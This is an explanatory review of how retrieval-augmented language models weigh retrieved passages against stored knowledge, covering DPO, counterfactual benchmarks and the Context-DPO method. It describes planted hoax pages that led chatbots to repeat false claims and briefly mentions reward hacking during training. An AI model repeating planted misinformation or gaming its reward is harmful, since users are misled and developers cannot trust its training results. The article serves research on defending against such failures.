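# Following retrieved passages or trusting stored knowledge: how preference training sets the balance in retrieval-augmented language models

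## Retrieved passages, stored knowledge and preference training

A large language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Those facts stop changing when training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this limit. For each question, a search system looks for passages in an outside collection, such as the web or a company's files, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model writes its answer from that input. Chat assistants that search the web and many tools for querying internal documents work this way.

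A retrieval-augmented model can answer from a retrieved passage or from its stored knowledge, and the two can disagree. Often the model should use the passage because it is newer than the training data, but sometimes the passage is out of date, mistaken or written to deceive. Which one the model follows depends partly on preference training, in which developers show the model pairs of responses and mark one of each pair as better. Researchers have used this training to push models in quite different directions, and they disagree about which is right.

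### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. Before asking their system anything, they cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that the search system can compare with the vector for a question. The stored vectors make up the index. One of their test questions was "Who is the President of Peru?", and it travels through the system like this:

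1. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same kind.
2. The retriever looks for the passages whose vectors give the highest score (an inner product) with the question's vector, and keeps the top few. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training.
3. The system joins the question and the retrieved text into one input.
4. The generator, which is the language model proper, produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends both on the input and on the generator's weights.

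The original system ran the generator on each passage separately and then combined the results, giving more weight to passages with higher search scores. Systems today more commonly put several passages into a single input.

If the search returns Reuters' *Peru's Fujimori takes power, extending Latin America's rightward tilt*, a July 2026 report on Keiko Fujimori's inauguration, a model asked who Peru's president is can answer "Keiko Fujimori". Without that report, a model whose training data ends in mid-2025 would probably answer "Dina Boluarte". LB.ua's *Новий президент Перу Хосе Джері склав присягу* (2025) reported that José Jerí replaced Boluarte in October 2025. Fujimori is the country's tenth president since 2016, so a stored answer to this question soon becomes outdated.

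Lewis and colleagues tested how much the index controls the model's answers. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then ran the same model with a Wikipedia index from each date. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With mismatched dates, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Swapping the index updated the model's answers without further training.

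The weights still contributed. On one standard question set, the model answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. In another test, it needed a passage to start writing the title of a Hemingway novel but could finish it without one.

### When the two sources disagree

A model's stored knowledge, which researchers also call parametric knowledge, is what it can state from its weights alone. The context is the retrieved passages in its input. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two support different answers.

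In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions with a known answer and a supporting passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In an edited passage on the First World War, for instance, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought, the model in their example still answered "Germany". Most research on this subject uses edited texts like this, called counterfactual passages, because they are easy to make and researchers can tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's stored knowledge.

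Conflicts also arise with unedited text. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) points to updated information as a common cause, and *ConflictBank* (2024) adds misinformation and words with more than one meaning. Such conflicts are not rare, at least for smaller models. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the answers three open models gave without a document with the answers that real, unedited documents supported. On Natural Questions, a widely used question set, Llama 2 7B's answers conflicted with the document in 54% of cases and the larger Mixtral 8x7B's in 39%. On questions about news articles, the figures were 82% and 78%. Many of these conflicts are presumably recall errors that a good passage would fix.

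Either source can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The Peruvian question can illustrate all of them, taking late summer 2026 as the date of asking:

| Passage | Stored knowledge | Example | Source with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A recent news report and the model's weights both give Fujimori. | Both |
| Right | Wrong | Outdated memory: the report gives Fujimori, but the model's training data ends in mid-2025 and it has Boluarte. | Passage |
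| Wrong | Right | Outdated page: a profile from late 2025 gives Jerí. Planted page: a hoax article has the losing candidate taking office. In both, the model has Fujimori from newer training data. | Stored knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | The late-2025 profile gives Jerí and the older model has Boluarte. | Neither |

A model that always follows the retrieved passage will correct an outdated memory, but it will also repeat false claims from a planted page. If it always answers from its weights instead, it will ignore the planted page but keep giving the outdated answer. The two cases can be hard for the model to tell apart because in both, the passage supports one answer, the weights favor another, and there may be no reliable sign of which is correct. A date or a well-known publisher helps when the passage includes one, though a hoaxer can fake both.

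Planted pages already mislead commercial chatbots. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote on his blog that he was the best competitive hot-dog eater in his profession, citing an invented championship. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, described encountering a real company's fictional website and unreliable AI search answers while finishing an investigative story.

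The hot-dog case does not quite fit the table. No model had a stored answer about a contest that someone had just invented, so the false passage did not conflict with any specific knowledge. A method that teaches a model when to prefer its own knowledge may not help much there.

### Preference pairs and Direct Preference Optimization

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In the older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model that predicts which response people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, by minimizing this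 loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt. In a RAG system it contains the question and the retrieved passages.
- $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
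- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same response. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model as it stood before preference training.
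- $\Delta(y)$ is therefore the change in the log-probability of response $y$ since preference training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

The formula comes from the older method. There, the language model maximizes its reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem: the best model gives each response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

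$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, gives the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the expression inside the DPO loss, where the language model also serves as the reward model.

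The DPO loss therefore measures how much more likely the preferred response has become relative to the reference model, compared with the rejected response. It does not depend on the absolute likelihood of either response. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift away from the reference is enough to make the loss small, so the trained model stays closer to where it began.

This worked example uses the edited First World War passage and the question of whom the United States fought. "Taiwan", the passage's answer, is marked as preferred, and "Germany", the true answer, is marked as rejected. The log-probabilities below are invented.

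| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| "Germany" | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both changes are zero and the loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. After the training in the table, the difference between the changes is $2.0-(-2.0)=4.0$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the input to $\sigma$ is 2.0 and the loss falls to 0.127. With $\beta = 0.1$, the input is only 0.4 and the loss is 0.513, so training would keep widening the gap between the two responses. The weight on each pair also shrinks as the model learns the correct order. Here, with $\beta=0.5$, it drops from 0.5 to about 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

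Swapping the labels, so that "Germany" is preferred and "Taiwan" rejected, teaches the model the opposite habit, even though the passage, question, responses and algorithm are unchanged. For the model in the table, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes −2.0 and the loss rises to 2.127. Training now makes "Germany" more likely and "Taiwan" less likely. Whether DPO teaches a model to follow its sources therefore depends entirely on the labels. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) labels the passage's answer as preferred.

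If every passage in the swapped version of the training data is false, a model can reach a low loss by giving true answers or by ignoring passages, and both behaviors fit the pairs equally well. In the unswapped version, a model can also learn either to read carefully or to copy the nearest name. What a model learns from preference training depends on which cases the developers include as well as how they label them.

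In reinforcement learning with a scored reward, the model writes its own responses during training, a reward function gives each one a score, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or the more recent GRPO, which needs less memory, makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, when developers know the right answer, from a check against it. DPO learns only from responses already in its dataset, whereas a scored reward can also reinforce a response nobody wrote in advance, such as one pointing out that the passage looks wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with a scored reward takes more computation and is less stable than DPO. It also warns of reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good.

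### Scores for reliance on the passage

Most studies of counterfactual passages report three numbers, which go back to Longpre and colleagues. In the version that Bi and colleagues use:

- $P_c$ is the percentage of responses that match the answer in the passage. Bi and colleagues leave out responses that mention this answer only to deny it, or that also give the original one.
- $P_o$ is the percentage of responses that match the original, true answer.
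- $M_R$, the reluctance ratio, is the share of original answers among the responses that match either one:

$$M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_c + P_o}$$

Longpre and colleagues called this the memorization ratio. On single-fact questions, Bi and colleagues measured a $P_c$ of 61.5 and a $P_o$ of 25.6 for Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The ratio is 25.6 / (61.5 + 25.6), or 29.4%, which matches their reported figure.

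The remaining 12.9% of responses matched neither answer, and $M_R$ ignores them. A model that gave the passage's answer 6% of the time, the original answer 2.5% of the time and nonsense otherwise would have almost the same ratio, so $P_c$ and $P_o$ are worth checking too. Using the ratio also assumes that the model knew the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage, but a model can do that by copying the answer from the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio cannot distinguish between behaviors on questions where the model may not have known the answer.

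Accuracy on unedited passages does not show whether a model uses them, because the model can answer correctly without them. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on the supplied document separately from how the answer changes when the key evidence is altered.

Calling a high $P_c$ good or bad involves a value judgment, because on a counterfactual passage every response that counts toward it is false. A researcher who wants models to stick to their documents sees a high $P_c$ as success, while one who worries about planted pages can see it as a vulnerability.

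### The positions

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) sorts existing methods for handling conflicts between retrieved passages and stored knowledge into five families. These include "context-faithful" methods, which favor the passage, "memory-faithful" methods, which guard against misinformation, and methods that aim for factual accuracy. In preference training, the dispute is over which response to reward.

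Developers can always reward the answer in the retrieved passage, which suits a tool meant to report what a set of documents contains. They can instead reward the correct answer, whether it comes from the passage or the model's stored knowledge, provided they know the correct answer when they build the training data. Some researchers focus more on the mix of cases, and train on balanced amounts of helpful, misleading and irrelevant passages so that the model can't consistently earn rewards by always copying the passage or always ignoring it. Developers can also let whoever writes the prompt choose, by rewarding the model for following instructions about which source to use.

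The remaining position is that a model should be able to report both what the source claims and what it would answer itself, without having to pick one. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar approach in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, in which a model should notice the conflict, identify the specific information in dispute, and give a distinct answer for each side.

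## How models behave when a passage contradicts them, before special training

Researchers measured how language models handle contradicting passages years before anyone used preference training to change that behavior. Some studies found that models kept answering from stored knowledge, while others found that models gave up correct answers after reading a single false page. The studies differed in which facts they used, how they falsified the passage and how many passages the model saw, and these differences explain much of the disagreement.

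### Swapped names and stubborn readers

Models sometimes keep giving a stored answer when a passage contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues trained one copy of T5, a text-generating model from Google, to answer Natural Questions from a single retrieved passage and another to answer NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They then replaced the answer in each test passage with a random one of the same type. The Natural Questions model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the NewsQA model up to 75%.

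The memorization ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in the model's question-answering training data. For the Natural Questions model, it was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared there, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. For answers that appeared in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a version of T5 with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

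When Longpre and colleagues trained the model on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, it relied more on memory. This makes sense, since passages that often lack the answer do less to teach a model to use them. Simply adding swapped-name examples to the training data cut the memorization ratio on training questions to 2.6% and raised accuracy on unedited NewsQA questions from 21.4% to 25.8%.

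Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, suspected that models fell back on memorized answers because they were given only one passage. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that can read 100 passages together, and swapped the answer in every passage that contained it. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1% when the model was trained and tested with one passage and 3.6% with 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it fell from 34.8% to 8.5%. The search results contained the right answer almost 89% of the time with 100 passages and less than half the time with one, so the model trained with 100 had learned that the answer was usually in the passages.

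A model with a low memorization ratio can still read poorly. Chen and colleagues also edited passages so that they no longer supported the answer, for example by changing "won the AFC East" to "did not win the AFC East". Even when they negated every sentence containing the answer, the 100-passage model gave that answer 71% of the time. The same model gave the original answer in only 2.4% of cases once the name was gone from the passages, so it was mostly copying a name that looked like an answer and relying little on memory.

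### Coherent passages and credulous models

Swapping a name can make a passage contradict itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of an edited text in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which looks more like a reasonable response to a contradictory text than like stubbornness.

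To test more convincing passages, Xie and colleagues built their conflicts in four steps:

1. They asked a model each question without any passage and recorded its answer, along with the background information it gave in support.
2. They changed the answer and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the changed version.
3. A separate model checked that each text really supported its answer.
4. They showed the first model its own background information as evidence and dropped any question on which it then changed its answer.

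Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2. The models, especially the commercial ones, tended to keep their own answers when given passages with swapped names. They mostly switched to the passages' answers when ChatGPT had written the passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the memorization ratio with two ChatGPT-written passages was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that disinformation could easily deceive these models.

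However, their coherent passages also used repetition and invented authority. One of them, which presents the Mauritanian town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website and describes a royal palace. The test therefore cannot show how much coherence, repetition and invented authority each contribute.

The same models again tended to keep their own answer when a passage supporting it appeared beside the false one. GPT-4's memorization ratio rose to 65.4% with one passage on each side and was still 50.3% when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues had swapped the answer in a random half of the relevant passages, their model gave the original answer to 52% of Natural Questions and the substitute to 25%.

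Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It is less clearly a fault than the name suggests, since a model that has stored the right answer should use it when its sources are evenly split. In weaker models, part of the effect came from the order of the passages. Llama 2 7B favored whichever passage came last. Its ratio was 33.3% with the supporting passage first and 82.8% with the opposing passage first, while GPT-4's ratio barely changed with the order.

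### How well known the fact is

Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 held on to its answer more often when the question concerned a famous subject, with a memorization ratio of about 80% for the most popular questions when it saw a passage on each side. Fame is only a rough guide to what a particular model has stored, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured memory strength directly. They asked each model seven paraphrases of a question, grouped the matching answers and computed

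$$S = \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the seven answers that fall into group $i$. Seven matching answers give a score of 0, the maximum. If six match and one differs, the score is about −0.41 with natural logarithms, and seven different answers give about −1.95. Li and colleagues' "high" group runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers agreed.

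Every model tested kept its stored answer more often as memory strength rose, and the effect was largest for the GPT models. When given one sentence contradicting its answer, GPT-4 kept that answer on 13.3% of PopQA questions but 50.0% of Natural Questions, which mostly concern better-known subjects.

Li and colleagues also varied how they presented the evidence. The table gives results on Natural Questions, where each model had to choose between its stored answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain". The three percentages in each cell follow that order.

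| Evidence against the stored answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0 / 48.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 56.4 / 41.6 | 7.2 / 92.8 / 0.0 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 / 80.9 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 88.2 / 11.5 | 6.8 / 93.2 / 0.0 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3 / 87.3 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 93.1 / 6.7 | 3.3 / 96.7 / 0.0 |
| Three sentences with added details (slightly fewer questions) | 39.9 / 58.6 / 1.5 | 3.7 / 71.3 / 25.0 | 4.8 / 94.1 / 1.1 |

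Paraphrases changed the most answers, and added details changed far fewer. For GPT-4, simple repetition produced most of the effect. This casts doubt on the idea that models weigh evidence, because repeating a sentence three times adds no evidence.

Memory strength explains differences between questions better than differences between models. Claude 3.5 had strong memory but rarely kept its stored answer, choosing "Uncertain" instead. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six models, yet it kept its stored answer on 26.4% of Natural Questions items when given one contradicting sentence, far more often than the older Llama 2 7B.

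*FaithEval* tests models with passages that contradict common-sense facts almost any model has stored (the title's example is a Moon made of marshmallows). It also includes passages that lack the answer, where the model should respond with something like "unknown", and sets of passages that disagree, where it should report the conflict. The benchmark contains 4,992 question-passage pairs, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing suite that includes it.

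On the counterfactual questions, a model's score is how often it gives the passage's answer. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reproduces scores of 41.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 73.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1 scored 68.5% with 8 billion weights and 55.2% with 70 billion. This fits the idea that larger models' stored knowledge is harder to override, but Cohere's Command R+ beat the smaller Command R, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 tied at 55.7%.

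*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that added context changes a model's answers about static facts more easily than its answers about disputed facts or facts that change over time. This is a drawback for retrieval, since facts that change are a main reason to use it.

### How far the claim is from the truth

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far the edited passages were from the truth, from slightly wrong to absurd. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. In the documents, they multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They replaced names with slightly different, invented or comical ones, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

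Models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own. In one example, without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg from an edited one, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

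Because the models' own answers were sometimes wrong, Wu and colleagues could measure how often a model accepted a wrong passage over its own correct answer, and how often it kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage. The percentages below leave out responses that matched neither the model's original answer nor the passage's.

| Model | Model right, document wrong: follows document | Model right, document wrong: keeps own answer | Model wrong, document right: follows document | Model wrong, document right: keeps own answer |
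|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

The paper's summary reports that models drop correct answers for wrong documents "over 60% of the time", but in these results only the two OpenAI models did so that often. Claude Opus dropped correct answers about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted correct documents equally often. A model can therefore resist false documents better without rejecting more true ones, at least when many of the false documents are far from the truth.

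In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that when they replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, the model still gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions with familiar answers. They suggested that this tendency may accidentally give such models some protection against planted pages with obviously false claims.

### The wording of the prompt

The studies also gave their models different instructions. Xie and colleagues told models to answer from the evidence provided, but the models still rejected the garbled swapped-name passages. Li and colleagues offered "Uncertain" as an option, and Claude 3.5 chose it for 41.6% of Natural Questions when it saw one contradicting sentence. A test without that option would have forced those responses into one of the other two categories. Wu and colleagues used a standard template based on popular open-source RAG software.

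These differences make it risky to compare percentages across studies. They also affect how a result should be interpreted, because a model that repeats a false claim may just be following an instruction to use only the supplied text.

### Swapped names and real documents

Most of these tests set a correct memory against a false passage. Developers usually add retrieval for the opposite case, where the memory is wrong and the passage can correct it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* examined that case with questions from six datasets. The researchers kept only the questions where the real document contradicted a model's wrong answer, then asked them again with the document provided.

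Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in only 1.6% of these cases on average, and Mixtral 8x7B in 2.2%. On NewsQA, where T5 had often kept its stored answer, the figures were 0.8% and 0.5%. The difference from T5 is large, but other factors may explain part of it. T5 had trained on NewsQA itself, and a model's stored knowledge is probably weak on questions it gets wrong. Every document in the test also contained the right answer, which real search does not guarantee.

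The more common failure was misreading. In about 21% of cases, both models changed their answer to another wrong one. An update was also more likely to fail when the document contained the model's original wrong answer. In the Peruvian example, a model that has stored Boluarte might do worse with an article about Fujimori's inauguration if the article also mentions Boluarte.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, went further by retrieving passages from Google and Bing for 1,329 claims that human fact-checkers had already assessed. They added the fact-checkers' summaries and paid annotators to mark whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-passage pairs.

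About half of the automatically retrieved passages in DRUID took no clear position or did not contain enough information to settle the claim. Swapped-name tests omit this case because their passages always contain an answer. Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with CounterFact, a dataset of short template sentences with altered facts. Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, but such conflicts were rare in the retrieved data. They found that artificial data exaggerates how strongly passages sway models and how often a passage pushes a model away from the position the passage supports. No single property of the real passages, such as length or difficulty, predicted when a model would fail to use them.

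Hagström and colleagues counted conflicts differently from the question-answering study, which found high conflict rates on Natural Questions and NewsQA. In that study, every document held a definite answer, so any wrong answer in the model's memory could produce a conflict. Hagström and colleagues, who found that conflicts were rare, counted one only when the model and the passage both took a clear side. The conflict rate in a deployed system therefore depends heavily on the questions it receives and the passages its search returns.

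Real conflicts also take more forms than a swapped name. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators read the top ten Google results for each query and labeled how they disagreed. Some results were out of date, some expressed opposing opinions, and others gave different information that was all correct. In the last two cases, choosing one answer is wrong. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines artificial and real material by testing models on CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions with helpful, conflicting and irrelevant passages.

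All of the figures above come from models dating from 2024 or earlier, many from 2023 or before. The rates may not hold for the chat models of 2025 and 2026, which have had more training and often reason at length before answering. The factors that moved the rates, such as memory strength and plausibility, seem more likely to carry over, but that is a guess. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses a design that would suit newer models. It asks each model every question five times without evidence, then tests the model with contradicting passages only on facts that its answers show it has stored.

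## The case for following the passage: Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues consider it a fault when a model's stored answer overrides a supplied passage, and they designed Context-DPO to correct this through training. They also built ConFiQA, a dataset of questions with passages that contradict what the model has stored, which provides both the training pairs and the main test.

### Why a model should follow its passage

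The argument for following retrieved passages is that a model's stored knowledge has gaps. Some facts are out of date, and training may never have covered narrow subjects such as a company's internal rules. An operator who connects a model to a set of documents usually wants to fill those gaps, and gains little if the model answers from memory anyway.

An answer tied to a passage is also easier to check and correct. A reader who doubts it can look for the claim in the document, and an operator who finds a mistake can fix the document. Neither is possible when the answer comes only from the model's weights. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues call faithfulness to the supplied context crucial for reliable information-seeking systems.

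This argument does not require the passage to be true. Under it, whoever chose the documents is responsible for their accuracy, which is reasonable for a hospital's own guidelines but much less so for the open web.

Earlier attempts to make models follow retrieved passages changed the prompt or how the model picks its next token. Bi and colleagues object that these methods leave the model itself unchanged. They recommend that developers routinely train models for context faithfulness.

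### How ConFiQA is built

ConFiQA stands for Context Faithfulness Question Answering. Bi and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They collected subjects from the most-visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2023, so that models would have strong memories of them.
2. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took 30,295 triples covering 5,042 people, places and things. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). They used 41 relations, including "capital", "author" and "spouse".
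3. For harder questions, they joined two, three or four triples into a chain in which the object of one triple is the subject of the next.
4. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject, with the true fact included. It also wrote a question that names only the first subject in the chain.
5. They swapped the object for another of the same type, so that Kyiv moved to South America, and replaced the original throughout the description, including its aliases and related word forms.

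GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the true facts because a model asked to describe a false one might ignore or contradict it. The descriptions also contain plenty of detail unrelated to the question, which mildly imitates noisy search results.

The dataset has three tasks with 6,000 items each.

| Task | Links in the chain | False links | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA (question answering) | 1 | 1 | Which continent is Kyiv in? Passage's answer: South America |
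| MR (multi-hop reasoning) | 2 to 4 | 1 | What is the currency of the country the film *Gully Boy* comes from? Passage's answer: the US dollar, because the edited text makes an Indian film American |
| MC (multi-conflicts) | 2 to 4 | All | Who is the head of state of Bobby Moore's country? Passage's answer: Željko Komšić |

### Bobby Moore, American

The MC example shows how a fact becomes a training pair. Its question is "Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship?", and answering it requires knowing Moore's country of citizenship and that country's head of state.

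| | Moore's citizenship | That country's head of state |
|---|---|---|
| True chain | United Kingdom | Charles III |
| False chain | United States | Željko Komšić |

Komšić is a Bosnian politician, but in the edited text he is president of the United States, and Moore is an American who helped the American team win the 1966 World Cup. In an MR version of the question, only Moore's citizenship would be false, and the answer would be the real American president. Bi and colleagues list Joe Biden as that president, but he left office in January 2025, so this fact in the dataset is now out of date.

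Bi and colleagues then turn each chain into a response by filling in sentence templates. In the faithful response, Moore is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state is Komšić, so the answer is Komšić. In the stubborn response, Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. Both responses follow the same prompt, which contains the edited text and the question. They then train the model on these pairs with the standard DPO loss, marking the faithful response as preferred and the stubborn one as rejected.

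The two responses share the same wording and reasoning steps and differ only in the facts, so DPO can reward little besides the choice of source. As an example of the scale of this training, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), an audit of several training methods, includes a DPO run with three passes over 4,500 ConFiQA pairs and $\beta$ set to 0.5.

The swaps did not always produce coherent text. One passage credits the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer but later praises "Williams' music". Llama 2 7B answered "John Williams", which Bi and colleagues present as a stubborn response. It could equally be a sensible reading of a garbled text, like the "Washington D.C." answers in Xie and colleagues' tests.

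### Scores before training

Bi and colleagues first tested eight models on ConFiQA without Context-DPO training. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of QA questions ($P_c$) and the original answer to 56.7% ($P_o$). On MC, its $P_c$ was only 1.6%. On QA, $P_c$ was 32.6% for GPT-4 and 27.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but 61.5% for the much smaller and older Llama 2 7B.

Newer and larger models tended to score lower. Bi and colleagues suggest that better-trained models become more confident in their stored knowledge. Their evidence on size alone is limited, since the clearest comparison is between two versions of Llama 2. The larger version, which has 13 billion weights, scored 55.3. The researchers acknowledge that the trend needs more testing.

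These scores are now dated, and the trend has not held everywhere. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B, without special training, gave exactly the passage's answer to 64.2% of the QA questions in its test set. The earlier Qwen2 7B had a $P_c$ of 24.0 in the original study. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is evidence against the idea that each new generation follows its passages less.

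Models from 2026 still struggle with false passages. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored 39 models on pairs of passages for the same question. A model passed if it answered correctly from the passage containing the answer and declined when the key information was missing. On one group of questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B passed 70.7% with the original passages and 34.8% with counterfactual ones. Part of the drop came from the model declining more often when the passage containing the answer was counterfactual (13.3% against 8.9%).

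### What the training changed

Bi and colleagues trained four open models. The table gives $P_c$ before and after training. The last two columns average the gains over the three tasks, first in percentage points and then relative to the starting score.

| Model | QA | MR | MC | Average gain, points | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 | 17.9 | 35% |
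| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 | 28.4 | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 | 33.0 | 152% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 | 44.9 | 280% |

The paper's summary reports improvements of "35% to 280%". The 280% is for Qwen2 7B and is the average of three relative gains: 210% on QA, 182% on MR and 449% on MC. The MC gain is so large because the model's MC score started at only 10.0. Comparing the average of the three scores before and after training gives a gain of 242%. In percentage points, the gain is 44.9, still the largest among the four models.

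Bi and colleagues report a gain of 78% for Llama 3 8B, but the same calculation on their published scores gives 99%. The MR task alone gives 78%, so they may have reported that task instead of the average.

Training brought the models' scores much closer together. On MC, they ranged from 10.0 to 38.8 before training and from 46.7 to 54.9 after it. A large relative gain therefore reflects how rarely a model followed the passage at first more than how faithful it became.

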